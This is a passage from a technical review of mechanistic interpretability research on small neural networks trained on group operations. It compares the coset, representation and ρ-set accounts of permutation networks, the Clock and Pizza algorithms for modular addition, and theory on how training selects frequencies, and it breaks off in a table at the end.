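### Why the tests did not settle the dispute

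Most of the evidence for each account also fits the other, including the logits. The number of objects that c and ab send to the same place equals the number of cosets that contain both. The score from the standard representation is that number minus 1, and subtracting 1 from every logit doesn't change the network's predictions. A network could therefore match Chughtai and colleagues' formula perfectly without multiplying any matrices. A figure higher than 84.8% would not have distinguished the two accounts, because they predict nearly the same logits.

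Finding $\rho(ab)$ in the hidden layer is also weaker evidence than it seems. The permutation matrix of $ab$ is a 5 × 5 grid of ones and zeros that records whether $ab$ sends each object to each place. Any network that has computed all these coset memberships has therefore also computed the matrix, however it did so.

The targeted changes have a similar weakness, as Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, demonstrated. They made the same changes to networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups apart from 0 alone and the whole group, so the coset account cannot apply. (*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a looser structure in such networks, which it calls approximate cosets.) The results went in the same direction every time:

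| Change | Accuracy on $S_5$ | Accuracy modulo 53 | Loss on $S_5$ | Loss modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.6% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.071 |
| Swap the embeddings of a and b | 1% | 4% | 4.76 | 4.15 |
| Reverse the responses to both a and b | 100% | 99.7% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.066 |
| Reverse the responses to a only | 0% | 0% | 22.4 | 17.2 |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.9% | 3.7 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.0045 |
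| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 50% | 0.029 | 1.79 |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83% | 0.0021 | 0.78 |

The result for the absolute value had looked like good evidence for cosets, because the matrix account didn't predict it. Wu and colleagues have a more general explanation. ReLU(t) equals t/2 + |t|/2. The t/2 terms cancel when the network adds up its neurons, so only the |t|/2 terms affect the answer. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value roughly doubles those terms, which makes an already accurate network more confident. This would happen in any network where the t/2 terms cancel. The changes could have refuted the coset account if they hadn't had the effects it predicted, but their success does little to favour it over its rivals.

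A much more drastic experiment has the same problem. Jeong and colleagues calculated before training that a network for $S_5$ should need 16 of the 120 input dimensions, either those of the standard representation or those of its product with the sign. When they confined networks to one of these sets from the start, the median time to reach 95% accuracy on unseen pairs fell from 64,050 steps to 150. Unrestricted networks ended up with a median of about 90% of their embedding in one of the two sets. This is strong evidence that the dimensions matter, and predicting them is more impressive than finding them after training. But the dimensions of the standard representation contain exactly the patterns that one can build from the cosets of $H_1$ to $H_5$, apart from a constant, so the experiment supports what the two accounts have in common.

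### Vectors that the matrices permute

Wu and colleagues looked for structure that both teams had missed. They found finite sets of vectors that the group's matrices permute, which they call ρ-sets. For example, the three vectors from the centre of the equilateral triangle to its corners form a ρ-set, because each of the six matrices for $S_3$ permutes them. In the standard representation of $S_5$, the smallest ρ-set has five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, which are the corners of a four-dimensional version of the tetrahedron.

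Each neuron is associated with an ordered pair of these corners, u and v, and all the neurons in a circuit share one direction, p. The permutation a moves u to some corner, and the neuron's response to a is that corner's position along p. Its response to b is minus the position of the corner that b moves to v. With V for the set of corners, the circuit's score for c is

$$f(c\mid a,b)=-\sum_{u,v\in V}u^{\top}\rho(c)\,v\;\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[u^{\top}\rho(a)\,p-p^{\top}\rho(b)\,v\right]$$

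The factor $u^{\top}\rho(c)v$ is largest when c moves u to v. The minus sign turns it into a penalty, which applies only if the neuron is active.

This explains the values in Stander and colleagues' example. If the five corners lie at 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 along p, the formula gives exactly the responses of the neuron based on $H_1$ and $H_5$. The neuron responds identically to permutations that move u to the same corner, and those permutations form a coset. Every response is also a weighted sum of the entries of one representation's matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues found.

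The formula also shows why the neurons give the right answer together. Since a and b only move the corners around, one can relabel them and get the same total:

$$f(c\mid a,b)=-\sum_{u,v\in V}u^{\top}\rho(a^{-1}cb^{-1})\,v\;\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[p^{\top}(u-v)\right]$$

If c is correct, $a^{-1}cb^{-1}$ is the identity and the first factor is $u^{\top}v$. This factor is largest when u and v are the same corner, which is exactly when the ReLU term is 0, so the correct answer avoids the largest penalties. With corners of length 1 at the positions above, the correct answer scores 10. The best wrong answer swaps two neighbouring corners and scores 7.5. These scores are the same for every a and b, because the formula depends on the inputs and the answer only through $a^{-1}cb^{-1}$. For the standard representation, Wu and colleagues proved that no candidate scores higher than the correct answer,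 for any direction p.

Neither of the earlier findings implies the other. The character of the standard representation, for example, is built from a single representation but is not constant on the cosets of any nontrivial subgroup, and patterns that are constant on cosets can mix representations. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's list has both properties exactly when it comes from a ρ-set. Both teams had correctly described the individual neurons, but neither had worked out how the neurons combine. Chughtai and colleagues had treated the ReLU step as a black box. Stander and colleagues had explained when the responses cancel but not why the network learned those particular values, and badly chosen values would also produce sums near zero for many wrong answers.

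The new account also explained why networks prefer some representations. A complete circuit has at least one neuron for each ordered pair of vectors in its ρ-set. The smallest ρ-set for the standard representation has five vectors, so its circuit needs at least 25 neurons. The smallest for its product with the sign has ten, so that circuit needs at least 100 of the 128 available neurons. Across the representations of $S_5$, the size of the smallest ρ-set is a better predictor than matrix size of how often networks learn each one. The six-dimensional representation, which never appeared in the 50 runs, would need 400 neurons. The 128-neuron limit is not strict, however, since some networks learned a five-dimensional representation whose complete circuit would need 144.

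Later theory partly supports this account. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that each neuron converges to a single representation, in the simple form that Wu and colleagues observed. Their proof applies when the neurons square their input instead of applying ReLU and the network trains on the whole table.

### Turning the explanations into proofs

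To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues used compact proofs, a method developed by Gross and colleagues that turns an explanation into a guaranteed minimum accuracy. For each trained network, they built an idealised copy that follows the ρ-set formula exactly. The formula gives the same margin for every pair of inputs, so they could find it by running the copy once. They then calculated how far the real network's logits could be from the copy's. If the margin is larger than this difference for a given pair, the real network must answer that pair correctly.

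They tried this on 100 networks trained on $S_5$. For 45 of them, the proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running the network on all 14,400 pairs, but the 0.75 seconds doesn't include finding the ρ-sets, which often took several attempts. The proof's speed advantage should grow with the size of the group, because its number of steps grows with the square of the group's size, while brute force grows with the cube.

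The coset account guaranteed nothing for any of the 100 networks. Its idealised networks favoured the right answers, but by a margin much smaller than their possible difference from the real networks. The matrix account gave no useful guarantee either, because it doesn't specify what the ReLU neurons do. Wu and colleagues don't treat a guarantee of 0% as a refutation, since the assumptions they made in turning the coset account into a proof may have been too pessimistic.

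Their own account has limits. The guarantees on accuracy were either close to 100% or exactly 0%, with an average of 50.4%. Inspection showed that 45 of the 100 networks did not fit the ρ-set description. In some, the direction p varied from neuron to neuron. These networks tended to have a higher loss and larger weights, possibly because training had got stuck at a poor solution. In others, some pairs of vectors had no neuron. The share that didn't fit was 48% for $S_4$ and 78% for $A_5$, the group of even permutations of five objects. The method also gave no meaningful guarantee about the loss, even where it worked for accuracy.

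All of the $S_5$ networks, including the ones that the ρ-set account failed to explain, had the properties that the two earlier teams had described. By the earlier papers' standards, Wu and colleagues could have counted every network as a success. They learned only from the failed proofs that they didn't understand roughly half of their networks.

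## Do networks trained on the same task learn the same algorithm?

Networks with the same design and task can differ inside, as Wu and colleagues' permutation networks did, which limits what we can learn by explaining a single network. The universality hypothesis is that networks trained on similar tasks nevertheless learn similar features and circuits.

Chughtai and colleagues distinguish two forms of universality. Strong universality means that the same features and circuits appear in every network trained in a similar way. Weak universality means that the networks share underlying principles but implement them with different, somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. The strong form fails for modular addition, where a new random seed is enough to change the key frequencies, and for permutations, where networks use different representations. Chughtai and colleagues considered their results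 compelling evidence for the weak form.

The difference matters for learning about large models from small ones. Under strong universality, researchers could find a circuit in a small network and then look for it in a large model. Under weak universality, they could carry over only general principles, and Barez and colleagues warn that even a complete understanding of one model might not generalise to others. Chughtai and colleagues think that if neither form is true, the field should focus on automated methods that work directly on the models people care about.

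### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, cast doubt on even the weak form. They trained transformers to add modulo 59 and concluded that small changes in a network's design can make it learn a qualitatively different algorithm. They called Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the Clock and a newly discovered one the Pizza.

Both algorithms first place the numbers around a circle. The Clock then multiplies the coordinates of the two inputs to add their angles, whereas the Pizza averages the two points and uses absolute values to compute the answer from the average's direction.

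An ordinary clock face, with steps of 30°, shows the difference. To add 1 and 3, both algorithms place 1 at 30°, with coordinates (0.866, 0.5), and 3 at 90°, with coordinates (0, 1). The Clock then uses the angle-addition identities to compute the point at 120°, which represents 4.

The Pizza's average is (0.433, 0.75), a point at 60°, so it still has to double the angle. Zhong and colleagues' simplest version relies on the fact that |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. From the averaged point (x, y), it calculates

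$$\alpha=|x|-|y|,\qquad \beta=\frac{|x+y|-|x-y|}{\sqrt2}$$

Here, α is −0.317 and β is 0.612, so the point (α, β) is at about 117°, closer to 4 than to any other number. ReLU neurons can compute absolute values easily, because |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t).

Other pairs also add up to 4, and for these the two algorithms behave differently:

| Inputs | Distance of average from centre | Clock: score of 4 | Clock: best wrong score | Pizza: score of 4 | Pizza: best wrong score |
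|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.866 | 0.795 | 0.707 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.866 | 1 | 0.866 | 0.689 | 0.612 |
| 0 and 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.866 | 0.398 | 0.354 |
| 11 and 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.866 | 0 | 0 |

The average of 8 and 8 is at 240°, directly opposite 60°, but the absolute values turn both directions into the same answer. Each answer therefore owns two opposite slices of the circle, which is where the Pizza gets its name. For 11 and 5, whose average is at the centre, it can't choose an answer at all. In general, the scores for a candidate c are

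$$\text{Clock: }\cos(w_k(a+b-c)),\qquad \text{Pizza: }\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor in the Pizza depends only on the difference between the inputs.

### Telling them apart

Zhong and colleagues compared a transformer with ordinary attention to one that always attended equally to both inputs. Their first test, distance irrelevance, is the typical spread of the correct answer's logit among input pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by its spread over all pairs. A low value means that the difference explains most of the logit's variation, as it should in a Pizza.

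The second test, gradient symmetricity, measures whether a small change to a's embedding affects a logit the same way as a small change to b's. The Pizza uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so the effects should match. In the Clock, the effect of changing a depends on the value of b, and vice versa.

| | Equal attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
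| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Accuracy with only three circles left in the embedding | 91.4% | 100% |

The last row comes from a more direct test, in which Zhong and colleagues deleted everything from the embedding except chosen circles. With a single circle, the equal-attention network got 32.8% of pairs right, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain values of a − b. The Pizza formula explained about 99.2% of the variance in the remaining logits, and the Clock formula about 75.4%.

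The full network avoids these failures partly by using several circles, since inputs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. For each main circle, it also learned a fainter one with twice the frequency, on which opposite points land close together. This appears to be the same remedy that Yip and colleagues later traced to a second wave in each neuron. In Zhong and colleagues' network, the fainter circles did little by the end of training, when removing them lowered accuracy only to 99.7%.

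Zhong and colleagues added a setting called the attention rate to find out what determines which algorithm a network learns. At a rate of 0, attention is fixed and equal across positions. At 1, it is ordinary learned attention, and values in between mix the two. Low rates produced Pizzas and high rates produced Clocks, with a sharp change between them. The change came at a higher rate in wider networks, whose embeddings have more entries. Zhong and colleagues suggest this is because widening a network makes its linear layers more capable, while an attention head still produces one weight per position.

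Ordinary attention therefore makes the Clock more likely but does not guarantee it. After several attempts at a width of 1,024, Zhong and colleagues found a network with ordinary attention that was a Pizza by both tests. A Pizza-like pattern also appeared early in the training of one network with ordinary attention and gradually faded. Because the change between the algorithms is continuous, the researchers thought some networks might be hybrids that use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

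### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that all these networks follow a single, more general algorithm based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders.

Since 91 = 7 × 13, and 7 and 13 have no common factor, every number from 0 to 90 has a different pair of remainders modulo 7 and modulo 13. One can therefore add 50 and 51 modulo 91 by solving two smaller problems. Modulo 7, the inputs are 1 and 2, so the sum is 3. Modulo 13, they are 11 and 12, so the sum is 10. The numbers with remainder 3 modulo 7 are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those with remainder 10 modulo 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Both lists are cosets, and the only number below 91 in both is 10, so 50 + 51 is 10 modulo 91.

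A prime modulus can't be split into cosets like this, but a wave can group numbers in nearly the same way. Modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so it has the same value at 0, 6, 12 and the rest of that coset. Modulo 67, the wave of frequency 11 only nearly repeats, with values of 1 at 0, 0.996 at 6 and 0.982 at 12. A neuron that follows this wave responds almost equally to these numbers, then less and less with each further step of 6, until ReLU sets its output to zero. The McGill group calls such a run of evenly spaced numbers an approximate coset. Neurons with one frequency narrow down the possible answers, and neurons with other frequencies narrow them further.

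The number of frequencies this takes grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Suppose that a network adds up m cosines with random frequencies, as in Nanda and colleagues' formula. The group proved that the right answer beats every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}$$

Four frequencies are enough for an even chance of a lead with δ = 0.1 when n is 113, six when n is 1,130, and eight when n is 11,300. The exact theorem scales similarly, because n has at most $\log_2 n$ prime factors.

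The group tested this on networks with one to four layers, with and without attention, over many training settings and both prime and composite moduli. The number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically with the modulus. The sum of a wave in a and a wave in b, both at the same frequency, described most first-layer neurons well. Accuracy stayed at 100% over a wide range of settings when the group replaced neurons with these fits, although the later layers of transformers also needed waves in a + b.

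This is good evidence that the networks share much, but most of the evidence doesn't depend on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Any method that adds up cosines with random frequencies would need about log n of them, and Nanda and colleagues' network had already used five for n = 113. The definition of an approximate coset is also so broad that every neuron that follows a wave satisfies it, as the research group acknowledges. The theorem finds an answer by strict elimination, whereas the networks add up graded scores.

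The results modulo 66 relate more specifically to the theorem. All the designs favoured frequencies that correspond to exact cosets, which the Fourier account gives no obvious reason to expect. But the group had predicted that networks would use the exact theorem for composite moduli, and found that they often learned only one frequency that matched an exact coset, alongside others that did not.

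Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding are an exception to the logarithmic rule, as they learn all of the roughly n/2 available frequencies. Adding a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduces this to a handful, and the researchers don't know why.

The researchers conjecture that approximate cosets will appear in networks trained on any group, which would connect modular addition to Stander and colleagues' account of permutations. *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary $p$ groups reveals algorithmic structure* (McCracken, Ayestas Hilgert and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to groups whose elements are lists of numbers added modulo a prime, and reports a multidimensional version of the theorem for these groups.

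### Discs, circles and doughnuts

The McGill group's next paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), addressed the Clock and the Pizza directly. It studied all the neurons with the same frequency together. If there are 44 of them, each pair of inputs becomes a point in 44 dimensions, and the 3,481 pairs modulo 59 form a shape.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues model a neuron's value before ReLU as $\cos(w_ka+\phi_L)+\cos(w_kb+\phi_R)$, where the phases $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ shift the two waves. If the two phases are equal in every neuron, the values depend only on the sum of the two inputs' points on the circle, which is twice the Pizza's average, and they form a flat disc. If the phases are independent, the neurons keep the coordinates of a and b separate, and the values form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one angle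 for each input. The Clock would give a circle, since only a + b would matter, but they proved that a circle can't occur under their assumptions.

That proof doesn't rule out the Clock in practice, because it assumes that a neuron can add a function of a to a function of b but never multiply them, so the question has to be tested on trained networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded a Pizza network and a Clock network published by Zhong and colleagues. In both networks, two dimensions explained over 99% of the variance in the groups of neurons they plotted, and the shape was a disc. A network that had no attention and concatenated the two embeddings instead of adding them produced a torus.

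They also trained 703 networks of each of four designs and recorded which inputs activated each neuron most. If a neuron's phases are equal, its peak lies where a = b. Most peaks lay near this line in networks with equal or ordinary attention. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions, these two designs were about 0.03 apart, while each was at least 0.17 from the side-by-side design.

A third comparison counted the holes in the shape of each layer's representations. A disc has no loops, a circle has one and a torus has two independent ones. In 100 networks of each design and depth, both kinds of transformer mostly formed a disc first and a circle in later layers, though some discs persisted. The side-by-side networks formed a torus and then a circle. According to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, all four designs approximate the same map, which takes the angles of a and b to the angle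 of a + b. The disc is a flattened torus, so on this view the designs differ only in the intermediate shapes they form.

### Facts and levels of description

The dispute is partly factual. Zhong and colleagues described attention in a Clock network as multiplying the inputs, so that the hidden layer receives a point at the angle of a + b. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that the hidden layer mostly receives a sum of separate waves. With ordinary attention, they found that some neurons also receive a smaller component that depends on a + b, and they took this as a sign that attention multiplies only weakly. Their evidence on this point is better because they measured the hidden layer's input directly, including in one of Zhong and colleagues' own networks. It also agrees with Nanda and colleagues' finding that attention did only part of the multiplication.

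The difference that Zhong and colleagues measured persists, however. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated the two earlier tests on their own networks, the designs with equal and ordinary attention were 0.775 apart on gradient symmetricity, a large difference on the scale used for the peaks, but only 0.21 apart on distance irrelevance. The results for the two designs overlapped on both tests, so neither test could classify every network. The two kinds of network have similar overall geometry but typically differ in how they combine the inputs.

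Neither side has explained the networks that Zhong and colleagues set aside. Only 34% of their successful one-layer transformers had embeddings that formed clean circles, and for transformers with two to four layers, the share was 6% to 12%. Some of the others formed lines or three-dimensional curves. The threshold for a clean circle was strict, so many of the rest may have been slightly distorted Clocks or Pizzas. Still, the evidence for two algorithms comes from a minority of the networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained their networks with different settings, so their results don't show what the excluded networks were doing.

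The rest of the dispute depends on what counts as one algorithm. Zhong and colleagues identify the Pizza algorithm by the pattern in a network's logits, while the McGill group looks for a plan that different circuits can carry out. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues report in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* that both kinds of transformer contain Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and Clock-like interactions later on. Researchers who agree on every weight in such a network could still describe it as running a single algorithm or a mixture of two.

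Computer scientists were asking when two programs implement the same algorithm long before anyone reverse-engineered a neural network. Quicksort and mergesort produce the same sorted lists, but programmers call them different algorithms. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* describes two extremes, treating every program as its own algorithm or treating all programs with the same output as one algorithm, and considers the choice between them subjective. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) adds that the answer can depend on the intended use, and that a chain of tiny modifications can connect two very different algorithms. Varying Zhong and colleagues' attention rate in small steps produces something close to such a chain.

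Some researchers have tried to make the choice of level explicit. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that two networks have the same features if rotating one network's internal space aligns its features with the other's. By this definition, networks' activity can look alike even when their weights look unrelated.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. They test this by generating variants of each network that preserve its method, then checking whether internal activity distinguishes the two sets of variants. They tried the test on transformers they built by hand to decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the methods sorted the list, and two looked for duplicates by counting. On a scale where 1 means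 indistinguishable, similarity averaged 0.43 among the sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting methods. A graded measure like this suits the Clock and Pizza algorithms better than a yes-or-no answer.

The right level of description also depends on what a researcher wants to predict. Knowing the shared plan is enough to predict that a new network will probably use a few frequencies, but predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires knowing whether its scores depend on a − b. Even two networks that match at both levels can respond differently to damage.

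Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks without attention to add modulo 31 and varied the learning rule, which determines how errors change the weights. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same Fourier algorithm, and none produced the Pizza. This is less surprising given that the networks received their inputs side by side, a design that gave un-Pizza-like results in both earlier studies. But the number of neurons the networks used varied greatly. With a standard rule, the first hidden layer effectively used about 154 of its 256 neurons, compared with about 254 when every neuron received an equally strong learning signal. Networks that used more neurons coped better when neurons were deleted at random, while those that used fewer adapted to subtraction about twice as fast.

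## Can theory predict what a network will learn?

Researchers discovered Fourier features by inspecting the weights of trained networks. A derivation instead starts from the task, the network's design and the training rule, and shows what the trained weights must look like. If the derivation is right, it explains why training produces these features and also applies to networks that nobody has examined.

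### Weights written by hand

*Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) took an early step by writing down weights that solve modular addition. Its network has one hidden layer, no attention, and neurons that square their input instead of applying ReLU. Let $w_k=2\pi k/p$ for modulus p. A neuron of frequency k receives $\cos(w_ka+\phi)$ from the first number, a, and $\cos(w_kb+\psi)$ from the second, b. Its output weight for answer c is $\cos(w_kc+\phi+\psi)$. The input phases φ and ψ can take any values, but the output phase must be their sum.

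Squaring the neuron's input multiplies the two waves, and a product of cosines is a sum of cosines:

$$2\cos(w_ka+\phi)\cos(w_kb+\psi)=\cos(w_k(a+b)+\phi+\psi)+\cos(w_k(a-b)+\phi-\psi)$$

When the output weight multiplies the first term on the right, one of the resulting waves is $\tfrac12\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which doesn't depend on the phases. Every other wave the neuron produces still contains φ or ψ. Across many neurons with random phases, those other waves nearly cancel, while the phase-free ones add up. Modulo 113, summing $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over all 56 frequencies gives 56 for the right answer and −0.5 for every wrong one.

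Gromov then trained networks of this design with plain gradient descent. The learned weights were waves whose phases approximately followed the same rule. The trained networks reached perfect accuracy with fewer neurons than the formula requires, because training adjusts the phases so that the unwanted waves cancel better than they do with random phases. The formula also covers tasks such as $a^2+b^2$, by replacing a and b with their squares. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) extends it to sums of many numbers and reports similar weights in a network trained to add four numbers modulo 11.

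### Why a large margin favours single frequencies

Gromov's formula shows that a solution made of waves exists, but it isn't the only solution. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) gave an example of weights that give the correct answer for every pair without concentrating on a few frequencies, and asked why training avoids such weights.

Their answer uses the margin, which for one example is the right answer's logit minus the highest wrong logit, and for a dataset is the smallest of those differences. Doubling every weight raises the margin without improving the method, so margins should be compared only between networks whose weights have the same total size. An earlier theorem shows that as the penalty on large weights shrinks towards zero, the weights that minimise the penalised training loss approach the largest possible margin for their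 size.

Morwani and colleagues studied squaring networks with at least 4(p − 1) neurons on the full addition table modulo a prime p. They proved that in every such network with the largest possible margin, each neuron uses a single frequency and obeys Gromov's phase rule, and every frequency appears in at least one neuron.

The proof begins with an easier problem, in which the average over all pairs and all wrong answers replaces the worst case. Each neuron then contributes to the total independently of the others. Let $A_j$, $B_j$ and $C_j$ be the strengths of frequency j in a neuron's two lists of input weights and its list of output weights. If the phases line up, the neuron's contribution is proportional to

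$$\sum_j A_jB_jC_j$$

The limit on size applies to the squares of these strengths, which forces each neuron to use a single frequency. A neuron with strength 1 at one frequency in all three lists contributes 1. A neuron that splits the same sum of squares equally between two frequencies has strength 0.707 at each and contributes 2 × 0.707³, or 0.707. With ten frequencies, it contributes 0.316. A mismatch between the phases reduces the contribution further, which explains the phase rule.

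A network that used only one frequency would do well on average but badly in the worst case, since some wrong answer is always next to the right one on the circle. The margin is largest when all the wrong answers get the same score. A function that is high at one value and equal everywhere else needs a wave at every frequency, so the network must use every frequency.

This last conclusion doesn't match the best-known example. For arithmetic modulo 113, the theorem requires 448 neurons. Nanda and colleagues' transformer had 512 but used only five of the 56 frequencies. The theorem does fit the McGill group's finding that networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding, the design Morwani and colleagues analysed, learn all the available frequencies. It therefore gives a reason why each neuron has a single frequency, but not why a transformer uses so few frequencies.

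The theorem also measures a network's size by adding up the cubes of its neurons' lengths, whereas ordinary weight decay adds up the squares. With cubes, the average margin stays the same however the network divides a fixed total size among equally good neurons, so the proof can combine them freely. When Morwani and colleagues trained ReLU networks with ordinary weight decay, the strongest frequency typically held about 90% of the power in a neuron's input weights, compared with almost 100% in networks that met the theorem's assumptions.

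According to a second theorem, which covers groups such as $S_5$, each neuron uses one irreducible representation and every representation except the trivial one appears. The theorem requires 1,190 neurons for $S_5$. Chughtai and colleagues' networks had 128, so it does not apply to them, and they mostly learned two representations.

### How training selects a frequency

A theorem about the best possible weights doesn't show that training will find them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* follows the weights as they change during training. Its network uses the same input weights for both numbers, so under Gromov's rule the output phase is twice the input phase. Yip and colleagues had already found this relation in their transformers.

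The analysis assumes very small starting weights. The network then gives all answers nearly equal probability, and each neuron changes almost independently of the others. Within a neuron, each frequency also develops separately. Write α for a frequency's strength in the input weights, β for its strength in the output weights, and D for the mismatch between the output phase and twice the input phase. Early in training,

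$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}\approx 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D,\qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}\approx p\,\alpha^2\cos D$$

Meanwhile D moves towards zero, and it moves faster when the strengths are larger. Good alignment therefore speeds up growth, and growth speeds up alignment. Once the phases agree, the growth rate is roughly proportional to the square of the current strength, so small leads become decisive. If one frequency starts 10% stronger than another, the weaker one has grown only about elevenfold by the time these equations would make the stronger one infinite. (They stop applying long before that.)

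If all frequencies in a neuron start equally strong, the one with the smallest initial mismatch comes to dominate with high probability. The paper calls this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights determine the outcome. The mechanism explains which frequency a particular neuron ends up with. Every frequency appears somewhere in the networks the paper analyses, so the mechanism doesn't explain why a transformer's neurons share only a handful of them.

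### How unreliable neurons combine

A single neuron of this kind gives a poor answer because its output contains, besides the useful wave, waves that depend on its own phase. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* states a condition, called full diversification, under which these extra waves cancel exactly. Every frequency must have the same number of neurons, all neurons must have the same overall strength, and within each frequency the waves at twice and four times the neurons' phases must sum to zero. Three neurons with phases of 0°, 60° and 120° are enough to meet the last requirement.

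Under this condition, the logits have a simple form. Let [X] equal 1 if X is true and 0 otherwise, with all sums taken modulo p. Up to a constant factor,

$$\text{score}(c)=-1+\tfrac{p}{2}[c=a+b]+\tfrac{p}{4}[c=2a]+\tfrac{p}{4}[c=2b]$$

Modulo 23, for example, the inputs 3 and 8 give the right answer, 11, a score of 10.5. The wrong answers 6 and 16, which are double the inputs, score 4.75, and all the others score −1. Adding neurons doesn't remove these two false peaks. They come from a factor that depends on a − b, the same kind of factor that weakens the Pizza algorithm when its inputs are on opposite sides of a circle. The right answer still has a clear lead, so larger weights can make the prediction as confident as required.

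The researchers built networks by hand with 128 neurons of fixed strength to measure how much diversity in the neurons' frequencies and phases matters. The loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four, and about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all 11. Confining the phases to a fifth of the circle raised the loss to 4.82, worse than the 3.1 expected from uniform guessing.

### Order of learning in larger groups

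*Sequential Group Composition* studies which features a network learns first. The network receives k elements of a group and must output their product. Each element is represented by a rearranged copy of one fixed list of numbers, called the encoding, which doesn't have to be one-hot.

The starting weights are again close to zero. In this limit, a neuron stays small for a long time while it aligns with some part of the answer that the network hasn't learned yet. It then grows suddenly, and the loss drops. The loss curve looks like a staircase, with one irreducible representation (and its complex conjugate, if that is different) per step. The next representation ρ is the one with the largest value of

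$$\frac{\|\hat{x}[\rho]\|^{\,k+1}}{(C_\rho n_\rho)^{(k-1)/2}}$$

Here $\|\hat{x}[\rho]\|$ measures how strongly ρ appears in the encoding, $n_\rho$ is the size of ρ's matrices, and $C_\rho$ is 1 for real representations and 2 for complex ones. For modular addition, the network should learn the frequencies strongest in the encoding first. A researcher can therefore set the order by choosing the encoding. Networks trained on several groups followed the predicted order.

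With one-hot inputs, the usual choice, the formula gives every frequency the same strength. The theorem assumes no ties, so it doesn't predict which frequencies a standard modular addition network will learn first. For pairs of permutations in $S_5$, the formula gives 1 for the sign, 0.5 for both four-dimensional representations, 0.45 for the five-dimensional ones and 0.41 for the six-dimensional one. These values roughly fit the results of Chughtai and colleagues, whose networks tended to learn the sign and never learned the six-dimensional representation. But the formula can't explain why the networks learned one four-dimensional representation more often than the other. Wu and colleagues later explained this difference by counting neurons.

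The paper also covers longer sequences. For a cyclic group, its two-layer construction needs $(k+1)2^{k-1}\lfloor n/2\rfloor$ neurons. With n = 113, that is 336 neurons when k = 2 and over 315,000 when k = 10. Recurrent networks can avoid this growth by combining one element at a time, and deep networks can avoid it by combining neighbours in pairs. However, there is no proof that training produces these constructions.

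In June 2026, He and colleagues, largely the same group that had analysed modular addition, extended their approach to all finite groups. They describe training as increasing a quantity that measures how well a neuron's three lists of weights fit together, and they classified every point where the increase could stop. Some of these points can be reached only from starting weights that have probability zero, and others are unstable, so the slightest disturbance moves the neuron away. At the remaining points, a neuron has one representation (together with its conjugate, if different), and its matrices of coefficients have rank one. A rank-one matrix is a column multiplied by a row, so specifying a 4 × 4 one takes seven numbers instead of 16.

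The proof has two gaps. First, it relies on an approximation to the loss that is accurate while the logits are small. He and colleagues show that the approximation stays close to real training over any fixed period if the network's initial scale is small enough, but the neurons reach their final form only as training time goes to infinity. Second, the theorem treats neurons one at a time. The researchers prove that the neurons together give the right answers, but only for commutative groups with no self-conjugate representations except the trivial one. For groups like $S_5$, the evidence that the whole network succeeds is experimental.

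The two 2026 papers both find that a neuron gains more from smaller representations, by a factor that falls as one over the square root of the matrix size. But when He and colleagues trained wide networks on $S_4$, more neurons learned the larger representations, because random starting weights contain more of those representations. These results are compatible, since the first concerns the order in which the loss falls and the second concerns the share of neurons. Neither result is enough to predict which representations a network with 128 ReLU neurons will learn.

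### How far the assumptions are from real training

| Result | Neurons | What training minimises or maximises | Starting weights | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morwani and colleagues | Squaring | Margin, for a fixed sum of cubed lengths | Not considered | Whole table |
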